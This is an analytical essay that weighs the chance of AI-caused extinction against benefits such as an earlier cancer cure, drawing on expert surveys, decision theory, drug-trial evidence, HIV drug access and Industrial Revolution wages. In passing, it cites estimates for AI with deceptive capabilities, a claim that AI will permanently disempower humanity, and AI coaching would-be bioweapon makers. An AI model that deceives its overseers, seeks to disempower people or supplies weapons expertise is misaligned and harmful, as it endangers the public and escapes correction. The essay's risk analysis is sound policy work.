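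Raz also thinks some refusals to trade are important in themselves. If a stranger offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would probably feel insulted. Raz holds that people who would put a price on companionship are incapable of having it, although he doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money. Many people feel the same about putting a price on lives. But a health service with a fixed budget has to decide whom to treat, and this feeling gives it no guidance.

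A better reason for doubt is that the prices people accept are for small risks. A worker who takes $10,000 for an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of death would probably not sell her life for $10 million, because she couldn't spend the money. When the risk is small, she will almost certainly live to enjoy her pay, in a world where other people still make things worth buying. Extinction would end both her life and that world. We therefore can't infer from her wages what would compensate humanity for a large chance of extinction, or whether anything would.

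Extinction and a cure for cancer both change people's chances of dying, as Jones pointed out. So for people now alive, we can largely compare years lost to cancer with years lost in a catastrophe, without converting lives into money. But counting years may not be enough, because even a single value can vary in quality as well as quantity. Someone may think ten healthy years after the age of 75 are worth neither more nor less than the first ten years of a child's life, without thinking the two are equal. And anyone who values humanity's unfinished work and later generations for their own sake can't measure the whole loss from extinction in years of life.

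### What experts estimate

Even if people agreed on how to value the outcomes, they would still need a probability of catastrophe. Nobody can calculate one from past frequencies, because AI has never killed a large share of humanity, so the available figures are people's judgements.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, it was 21.5%. With practical safeguards, the average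 estimate was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

These figures include outcomes far less severe than extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people (about one person in 8,200) or cost more than $100 billion. A catastrophe as defined in this report would kill far more people than that. The 18 risks overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated forecasts.

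Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 3%, while generalist forecasters with good track records put it at about 0.4%. Hubinger and Häggström put the danger above 10%, though they were answering a different question.

Wording can change the answers too. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One group gave a median probability of 5% that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is one of the ways the first could happen, so it can't be more likely.

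Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt that such numbers mean much and think that precise figures make guesses look objective. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many papers calculated probabilities or dates. One argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another speculated that systems built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Hardly any of the 81 discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on.

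Bareis and colleagues have a good case against treating any of these figures as a measurement. But a poor argument for a 10% risk is not evidence that the risk is small. Their review also leaves out a lot, because they searched two academic databases in September 2024, while much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and other publications. Their conclusion that policymakers should not give such scenarios priority is harder to justify, since they examined how good the papers' arguments are, not how dangerous AI systems are.

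Even rough estimates can settle some decisions. The estimates of 0.4%, 3% and 10% are all below the 29% that Jones's planner would accept for faster growth and halved mortality, and above Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28%. The 7% threshold for a cure for cancer alone falls between the estimates, so that decision depends on which expert's estimate is used. The comparison is loose because the estimates cover AI in general over long periods, while the thresholds apply to launching one system. Weighting the three estimates equally gives an average of about 4.5%, but the equal weights are another guess.

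### When the worst cases decide the sum

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman found that uncertain probabilities can make the expected loss infinite. This happens when the probability of a loss does not fall fast enough as the loss gets larger. Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem.

A simple series shows how this can happen. Suppose a loss of 2 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 4 has a probability of 1/4, a loss of 8 has a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. If the probabilities were instead 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, with no loss in the remaining half of cases, the expected loss would be 2.

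A probability distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise from ignorance. We have to use a limited number of observations to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and extreme events are so rare that we learn little about them this way. Even if the true distribution has a thin tail, our uncertainty about its spread gives our best estimate of it a fat tail. In his model, welfare also falls very steeply as consumption approaches zero. Together, these two features make the value of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption infinite.

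Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount for protection. An economist can always put a ceiling on the possible loss, but the expected loss then depends on the ceiling. In the series above, a ceiling of about 1,000 gives an expected loss of 11, and a ceiling of about a million gives 21. Weitzman advised presenting results under many different assumptions about extremes and admitting that the analysis may give no robust answer.

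The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem requires both fat tails and welfare that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, fast enough to outweigh the declining probability. In his simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, and expected welfare stays finite if risk aversion is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite when k = 1.5 and risk aversion is 2.5, but not when k = 1 and risk aversion is 3.5. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was probably too thin for the theorem to apply. However, the historical record cannot include human extinction, because there would be no survivors to record it.

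Whether the theorem applies to AI depends on how bad the worst outcome can be. In Jones's model, extinction lowers an average American's utility from 6 to 0, which is a finite loss, so the expected loss is finite too. The loss could be unlimited if we counted an unlimited number of future people, or if there were no upper limit to the suffering AI could cause. Even with a finite loss, Weitzman's practical concern remains, because the answer still depends on values and probabilities that we have little evidence for.

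Nordhaus adds that extreme outcomes matter to a decision only if the decision can affect them. An asteroid too large to deflect gives no reason to prefer one defence policy to another. If the expected loss were infinite both with AI and without it, comparing the two totals would not show which was better.

### Planning for the worst case

If nobody has a usable probability, people could try to decide without one by using the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For the 100 people, the worst outcome is 10 each without the technology and 0 with it. Under maximin, they would therefore reject the technology, however small the risk and however good the cure.

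Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by the maximin rule. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, one dull and badly paid in New York and the other interesting and well paid in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she must fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York even if a crash is extremely unlikely, and she should never cross the street, because a car might hit her.

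The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on Rawls, limits maximin to cases where people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gaining more than the rule guarantees them, and cannot accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He also requires the threats to be realistic, so that people do not have to guard against every disaster they can imagine. The New Yorker can ignore maximin because airlines have good accident statistics and she cares a great deal about the better job.

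These conditions support caution about AI in some cases but not in others. Extinction is unacceptable, and the probabilities are unreliable. A healthy person with a comfortable income may also care little about the extra wealth that AI would bring. But a patient dying of cancer cares enormously about a cure, so the condition that people care little about the gains fails for her. Critics such as Bareis and colleagues would say that the condition about realism fails too.

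Maximin is one way to make precise the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. But stopping AI may carry a serious threat of its own. Humanity could give up advanced AI and then die out in an engineered pandemic that AI-designed vaccines would have stopped. The worst outcome is extinction with or without AI, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. To choose, people would have to decide which danger is more realistic, which again requires a rough judgement of probability.

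### Very small probabilities of vast losses

Expected value can also go wrong in the opposite way, by letting a tiny probability decide the matter when the stakes are large enough. Suppose humanity could have ten million billion (10¹⁶) descendants, and each of their lives counts as much as a life now. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million lives in expectation, about as many as cancer kills in a year. A regulator who followed expected value would delay a cure by a year for any larger reduction in risk, even one too small to detect. Someone who wants to launch sooner could reply, with just as little evidence, that the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction from another cause.

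Nordhaus gives a similar example in which deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If welfare falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, society should pay no matter how unlikely the impact is. But he thinks societies would tolerate a tiny risk when removing it is ruinously expensive.

One way to avoid such results is to cap how much an outcome can matter, but then additional lives eventually count for almost nothing. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but then many AI releases could each count as safe while their combined risk grew.

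The estimates for AI are much larger. Even the generalist forecasters' 0.4% is four million times one in a billion. Among the 8.2 billion people now alive, and leaving out future generations, that means about 33 million expected deaths, more than cancer kills in three years.

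## Whether the cure requires the dangerous system, and what delay and safety work would cost

A cure for cancer counts in favour of a dangerous AI system only if people could not get the cure without it, or would have to wait much longer. Suppose specialised tools, each built for one task such as designing drug molecules, would lead to a cure in 2045. A general system, able to do most intellectual work, would lead to a cure in 2035 but has a 2% chance of killing everyone. The general system's medical benefit is then that people get the cure ten years earlier.

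For people now alive, a cure for cancer justifies a risk of about 7% if the alternative is no cure at all, but getting it ten years sooner justifies only about 0.4%, because a year's delay loses as many years of life as a 0.04% chance of extinction. Jones's planner, with a risk aversion of 2, would accept a 29% risk for faster growth and halved mortality. If specialised tools could halve mortality by themselves, the general system would add only the growth, and by the same formula the planner would accept a risk of about 4%.

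Whether the cure requires the dangerous system also matters to people who reject weighing total benefits against total harms. A patient has a strong complaint against a ban on the general system only if the ban deprives her of the treatment. Someone who puts consent first might make an exception for an emergency, but hardly for one that people could handle more safely.

### The case for a general system

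The best-known argument that medicine needs general systems is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He grants that software that only analyses data cannot produce better data. He proposes instead a "virtual biologist" that does everything human biologists do, including designing experiments, directing robots or people to run them, and inventing new ways to measure things.

Amodei thinks that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could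 use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent limits progress, millions of copies of a talented AI could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate, many of them in parallel. Amodei therefore expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that this forecast includes the elimination of most cancers.

He doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to follow others. He acknowledges that his estimate is a guess. Successful researchers may also make repeated discoveries because they have the best laboratories and the most money, which an AI would need too. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, though he admits it is a narrow tool.

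### The case for specialised tools

Emilia Javorsky, a physician, doubts that superintelligence is the way to cure cancer, as she explains in her essay *AI vs Cancer* (2026) and an interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She points out that medicine already has more scientists than laboratories can equip. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments has stayed flat. An AI can reason from the known rules of physics and mathematics, but biology has no such rules, and more than 90% of the treatments that work in mice fail in people.

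Nobody can shorten the time testing takes. A COVID vaccine trial produces results quickly because people fall ill within days of exposure, but most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. AI can multiply the number of candidate drugs without adding patients to test them on. Companies also abandon drugs that work if sales won't cover the cost of approval, as with new antibiotics, which doctors use sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant.

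Javorsky interprets AlphaFold's success differently from Amodei. She argues that the program could learn how a protein's sequence determines its shape because scientists had spent decades adding sequences and shapes to a public database. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable, and the United States lacks even a shared national collection of cancer scans and genetic data. Where good data exist, specialised programs already find tumours in mammograms and predict which new compounds will be toxic. She would spend more on such tools and on projects like the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about two decades.

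She compares planned 2026 spending of more than $540 billion on superintelligence and its infrastructure with the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. Investors who gave up on data centres would not necessarily fund cancer research instead, which weakens the comparison.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics partly support him, since a trial needs fewer patients when a drug has a larger effect. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 680 patients in each group to detect a rise in the response rate from 10% to 15%, but only about 17 to detect a rise from 10% to 50%. A trial could therefore show quickly that a very good cancer drug shrinks tumours, but researchers would still have to wait five years to show that patients stay free of cancer for that long. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*,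 the physicist Nielsen (2024) expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones.

Javorsky's argument doesn't show that specialised tools will cure cancer, since they depend on the same patients, trials and data as a general system. But if those are what limit progress, both approaches should produce a cure at about the same time, and the general system would add little benefit for cancer patients. If the limit is talent, the general system could bring cures decades earlier.

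### A psoriasis pill and an enzyme

One drug designed with AI is now close to approval. Zasocitinib, a daily pill from the Japanese company Takeda, treats psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. In 2026 Takeda published results from two phase 3 trials, the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The trials enrolled 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, 33% of patients on the drug in one trial and 25% in the other had completely clear skin, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). The figure was about 1% on a placebo and 3% to 4% on an older pill.

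In June 2026, zasocitinib also beat a newer rival, Sotyktu. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin after 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration has not yet approved zasocitinib, but Takeda says the agency has accepted its application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

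This is strong evidence that AI can help design a good medicine without being superintelligent, but much weaker evidence about cancer. Sotyktu already acted on the same protein, so the designers only had to find a better molecule for a known target, which is easier than working out what causes a disease. Psoriasis drugs are also quick to test, because doctors can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared. Even so, more than four years will have passed between Takeda's purchase of the drug in 2022 and the agency's decision.

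The size of the trials also counts against Amodei's argument. A trial of a drug this effective needs only a few dozen patients to show that it beats a placebo. But researchers also have to look for side effects, and they would need to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 1,000. A smarter designer might make a safer drug, but researchers would still have to check that it was safe.

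In September 2026, Anthropic said its general model, Claude, had helped find a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. If the group is right, the discovery fits Javorsky's view that AI does best where people have already gathered the data. Even if Anthropic's account is correct, the enzyme system is a laboratory finding that may or may not lead to a treatment.

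The case does show that there are options besides narrow tools and superintelligence. General models available today can help biologists, so the benefit of building a more powerful one is only the help it would add beyond what existing models provide.

### Cures and weapons

The specialised route has its own dangers, because knowledge that helps cure people can also help kill them. Understanding how a virus spreads and how the body fights it helps researchers make better vaccines, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Chemists can use a program that predicts toxicity to avoid toxic compounds, but a poisoner could use it to find them.

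The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep the dangerous part secret would work for perhaps five years. Nielsen adds that an AI that obeys its user perfectly could still do enormous harm serving a doomsday cult. He thinks the most important issue is how much power a system gives to anyone, including itself.

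Building narrow medical systems separately from general ones can still reduce the danger. A program that reads mammograms cannot take over a country or teach a terrorist virology. General systems may be more dangerous because they supply expertise. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) cites research which found that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, rather than access to materials. An AI that could coach a beginner through that work would reduce this obstacle.

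Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether science as a whole is still worth speeding up if it also makes such weapons possible. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against a future "time of perils", when engineered viruses would raise the annual death rate. Faster science brings both the cures and the perils sooner. Leaving extinction aside, he finds faster science worthwhile unless the perils kill more than about 0.15% of the population a year. That would be about 12 million people a year today, more than die of cancer. The forecasts he uses are for far fewer deaths.

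Those forecasts come from the 2022 tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters also estimated the risk of extinction from AI. He infers an annual risk of extinction by an engineered virus of about 0.023% from the specialists' answers, more than 140 times the 0.00016% he infers from the generalists'. If the specialists are right, speeding up science does more harm than good once the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. That threshold rises to at least 20,000 years if the generalists are right.

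Clancy sides with the generalists, partly because the forecasters most worried about AI also rated natural disasters such as asteroid impacts 14 times as likely as the least worried did, which looks like general pessimism. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, and admits that even 6% could decide the matter if the loss were large enough. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as two separate goals. His estimates support funding more cancer research, but they leave out the danger from AI itself, so they can't justify building a system that might kill everyone.

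### Waiting to learn

When nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, delay can be useful because people learn in the meantime. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous flaw, and if it does, some of the sectors that use it will be unable to switch back. In the simplest version, a sector should switch when

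Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1) × Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is the yearly gain, which is the sector's output with the new technology (Qₙ) minus its output with the old (Qₒ). The right side is the expected loss. μ is the current probability that the flaw exists, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then show itself, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The bracket adds the old output the sector would lose and the damage it would continue to suffer. δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate.

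Every year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that the technology has the flaw. In the paper's main example, μ starts at 20% and a flaw would take 20 years on average to appear, so μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch to the new technology first, and the most dangerous ones last. Every sector has switched after about 40 years if the new technology has a modest growth advantage, and after almost 60 if the advantage is larger.

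Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a more capable technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that it also does more damage when it goes wrong. And if it will make people enormously rich for centuries, delaying it by a few years loses little of the benefit.

Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax its use, or allow it at first only in sectors where a disaster would do little harm. For example, a regulator might let hospitals use specialised cancer tools now and keep general systems away from laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

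Two features of Acemoglu and Lensman's model make the losses from waiting look small. In their main example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody loses anything by waiting at first. A finished cure for cancer, however, would be far better than existing treatments from its first day. They also assume that people learn equally fast no matter how many sectors have switched. Gans (2024) instead assumes that regulators learn about harms from actual use, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Regulators then learn little by delaying, so faster adoption can be better, especially if it is reversible.

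Gans's argument applies to harms from products such as biased hiring software, which an employer can withdraw, but not to extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it. But slow adoption gives little protection either if a single copy of a system, running in its developer's own data centre, could cause extinction. The developer then has to learn about the danger before building the system, from weaker models and controlled tests.

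### What safety is worth

Safety work also costs money, and Jones calculated in 2025 how much would be worth spending. At the usual American value of about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that $100,000 comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a 0.3% risk of death and gave up about 4% of a year's output in response.

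People should pay that much only if the money removes the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1%, safety work can remove at most half of it, and spending the equivalent of one year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, or more than $2 trillion a year for the United States. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations.

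In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was tiny or the work was ineffective. The main case would also give zero if spending a year's output removed only a tenth of the removable risk, instead of half. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety work reduces the risk, so the 8.1% mostly reflects the range of guesses Jones used. His more robust result is that removing a 1% risk is worth a great deal if people know how to do it.

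Jones assumes that AI will arrive, and in his model spending on safety doesn't delay it. Where spending can provide the same safety as a delay, it is better, because patients don't die waiting for a cure. But money can't replace all of the delay, because some failures may appear only after months of use, even if a laboratory doubles the number of researchers testing a model.

### Calls to slow down

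In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No discernible pause followed, according to *The right way to regulate AI* in the Oman Observer.

In 2026 AI developers themselves called for a slower pace. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. But outside inspection doesn't slow development by itself, and the other two steps depend on rivals and governments.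 President Trump promised the same month never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

The usual objection to a pause is that it lets careless developers take the lead while careful ones wait. Suppose again that a year of safety work would lower a system's risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If a rival might finish a system with a 4% risk during that year, waiting reduces the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. A national ban could likewise move the work abroad or, as Bostrom warned, into secret programmes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each company gains from moving early while others bear most of the damage, which suggests why promises to wait may not hold.

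This is a serious objection to pausing alone. It is weaker against an agreement that binds the main rivals and lets inspectors check compliance, though no such agreement exists. It also depends on the rival being close behind and not slowing down in response. A company that wants to launch has an obvious motive to believe both.

How many patients would die because of a pause depends on what it covers and what limits progress towards cures. If it applied only to training more powerful general systems, scientists could still use drug-design programs, screening tools and today's models. If trials and data are the limits, cures would arrive almost as soon as they would without a pause. If Amodei is right about talent and the pause delayed a complete cure for cancer by ten years, about 100 million people would die of the disease in that time, minus those the specialised tools could save.

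## Who would receive the benefits: evidence from medicine, earlier technologies and AI

The figure of 100 million deaths from a ten-year pause assumes that every patient would get the cure as soon as it existed. New medicines have rarely reached every patient that quickly, whereas extinction would kill everyone. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people, so about five-sixths of those killed would be from other countries. Whether people in those countries should want the technology depends on whether they would get the cure, how long they would wait, and whether anyone would compensate them for income they might lose. The history of medicine, the Industrial Revolution and the first years of generative AI provide some evidence.

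### Who dies of cancer and who gets treatment

Cancer killed 10.4 million people in 2023, according to *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025). About 66% of them lived in low- and middle-income countries. The same study forecasts that by 2050 annual deaths will rise by 91% in those countries and by 43% in high-income ones, mostly because populations are growing and ageing.

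Rich countries still have more cancer deaths per person because their populations are older. They have a sixth of the world's people but a third of its cancer deaths, so their residents are about two and a half times as likely as other people to die of cancer in a given year. Even if a cure reached everyone immediately, it would at first help the average German more than the average Nigerian.

Existing cancer treatments fail to reach many patients. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026) compares countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In the least developed group, a man has about an 11% chance of getting cancer before the age of 75, against more than 30% in the most developed. But his chance of dying of it is about 8%, not far below the 12% in more developed countries. Breast cancer is rarer in the less developed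 half of the world, but there are about 44 deaths there for every 100 new cases, compared with 22 in the other half. Part of this difference is due to screening, which finds small tumours that are easier to treat, and part is due to many women never getting the surgery and cheap drugs that doctors elsewhere have used for decades.

Sung and colleagues report that prevention could avoid about 33% of cancer deaths worldwide, and that earlier detection and better access to treatment could avoid another 15%. That 15% is nearly 1.5 million people a year who die of cancers that doctors already know how to treat. The figures for poor countries are rough because only one country in four has reliable data on cancer deaths, according to UICC's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026), and statisticians have to estimate the rest. Poor records could also make AI tools less useful in the places that need them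 most, if developers train them mainly on data from patients in rich countries.

If a cure reached only high-income countries, a year's delay would lead to about 3.6 million deaths instead of ten million. A 0.04% chance of extinction would cause as many expected deaths, compared with the earlier figure of 0.12%. People in other countries would lose nothing from the delay.

### How HIV drugs reached poor countries

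The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first drug against HIV, AZT, in March 1987, but the virus soon became resistant to it. In 1996 doctors began to combine three drugs, and within a year AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half. Around 2000, the combination cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. According to the World Health Organization, about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking it at the end of 2003, out of some six million who needed it. AIDS deaths worldwide peaked at about two million in 2004, although doctors had known since 1996 how to prevent most of them.

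Competition brought the price down. India then granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, so its companies could legally copy the drugs. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. That November, World Trade Organization members declared in Doha that countries could override patents to protect public health.

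Even $350 was more than most patients could afford, so foreign donors paid much of the bill. The largest were the Global Fund, which began work in 2002, and PEPFAR, which President George W. Bush announced in 2003. By 2023 the Global Fund was paying less than $45 per patient a year for a better drug combination. Treatment took about 20 years to reach half of the people with HIV. At the end of 2024, 31.6 million people were on treatment, or 77% of everyone with HIV, according to the United Nations programme UNAIDS.

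Even when drugs were cheap and donors were willing to help, patients did not always get treatment. President Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and delayed treatment, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that more than 330,000 people died as a result. Progress can also reverse. After the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, UNAIDS warned that permanently losing American money could cause about four million additional deaths by 2029.

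HIV drugs give some reason for optimism, because most people with HIV eventually got them and the price fell by more than 99%. But this took a worldwide campaign, Indian laws that let companies copy the drugs, and billions of dollars from taxpayers in other countries. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to help because HIV is infectious, which most cancers are not. And India has granted patents on medicines since 2005, so its companies could not copy a new cancer drug as freely.

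### A pill or a hospital procedure

How fast a cancer cure spread would depend on the kind of treatment. Kymriah, for example, won American approval in August 2017 for a form of childhood leukaemia. Doctors take immune cells from the patient, a laboratory alters the cells' genes so that they attack the cancer, and the doctors put them back. Novartis, the manufacturer, priced a single treatment at $475,000.

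A generic manufacturer can't simply copy this therapy, because a laboratory has to make each dose from the patient's own cells. Indian researchers nevertheless developed a similar one, NexCAR19, which India's regulator approved in October 2023. It costs roughly a tenth as much, but that is still about 20 times India's average annual income. Patients also need a hospital that can handle dangerous side effects, and many regions don't have one.

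A cure in the form of a pill could spread much faster. In December 2013 the American company Gilead launched sofosbuvir, a drug that cures most cases of hepatitis C, at $84,000 per course. Egypt, where the disease was very common, negotiated a price of about $900 the following year, and local manufacturers later sold courses for less than $100. The government then screened most adults and treated millions of people, all within about six years.

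AI might speed this up by designing drugs that are easy to manufacture and store. Software is even cheaper to copy than drugs, and a program that reads scans could help a clinic without a radiologist. But finding a tumour does a patient little good unless someone can remove it. If a region has no hospital that can give the treatment until 2060, its people gain nothing if the cure arrives in 2035 instead of 2045, but they would bear the same extra risk as everyone else if the faster route were more dangerous.

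### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

British workers in the Industrial Revolution are an obvious comparison for workers who face transformative AI. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named this period of near-stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

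Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. The new machines increased the demand for capital, so the rate of profit roughly doubled and owners took a larger share of national income. They saved part of that income and invested it in more machines, factories and railways. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. Population growth prolonged the pause in wage growth, because the economy had to equip more workers every year. When Allen removes population growth from his model, wages barely lag behind output.

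Historians disagree about the numbers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated output per worker using Allen's own method and got a lower figure. He also compared estimates of wage growth. The 12% is Charles Feinstein's estimate, while Gregory Clark's and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's are higher.

| Britain, 1780–1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen reported it | 46% |
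| Output per worker, as Crafts corrected it | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, using Allen's own cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

In Clark's figures, wages kept up with output over the whole period. Allen replies that Clark improved some of the price data but made other parts worse, and that even Clark's series shows a pause. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the optimistic wage series, but he disputes Allen's account of how national income was divided. Crafts estimates that workers received about 56% of it in 1800 and 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that their share fell to 44%. In Crafts's account, the share going to profits rose at the expense of landlords.

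Crafts gets this result by comparing wages with the prices of what Britain produced instead of the prices of what workers bought. Cotton cloth and other manufactures became much cheaper, so wages rose relative to the prices of British output even though workers could buy little more with them. Workers can therefore receive a stable share of national income and still wait a long time for better living standards.

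The averages also don't show that some people lost nearly everything. Before the machines came, spinning yarn by hand was probably the largest source of employment outside farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people did this work in 1770, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women. By 1851, less than 1% of the population worked in the textile factory jobs that the new technology directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. In an official survey of 1,563 parishes for a report published in 1834, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. No national unemployment statistics exist for the period, so nobody knows exactly how many spinners never found other work.

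Allen writes in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that spinning machines made yarn so cheap that demand for handloom weavers soared. Crafts reports that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms replaced them, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. Workers who prosper alongside today's AI systems could likewise lose their jobs to later ones.

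Nearly everyone in Britain today is far richer because of industrialisation, but the gains came too late for most of the people who lost first. A spinner who was 30 when she lost her work in 1790 would have been 80 in 1840. Cheaper cloth made up for a little of her loss, and her grandchildren may have done well, but nobody compensated her. Someone who counts only people alive at the time can't use her grandchildren's gains to justify her losses.

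AI could repeat the pause in wage growth, shorten it or make it permanent. If AI speeds up economic growth, workers might share in the gains within a few years, though they would also have less time to retrain. In Allen's model, wages recovered because people were still needed to work with the machines, so adding machines eventually made workers more valuable. But if AI can do nearly everything people do, more investment might not raise wages.

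### AI and jobs so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (those with the most tasks that AI could do).

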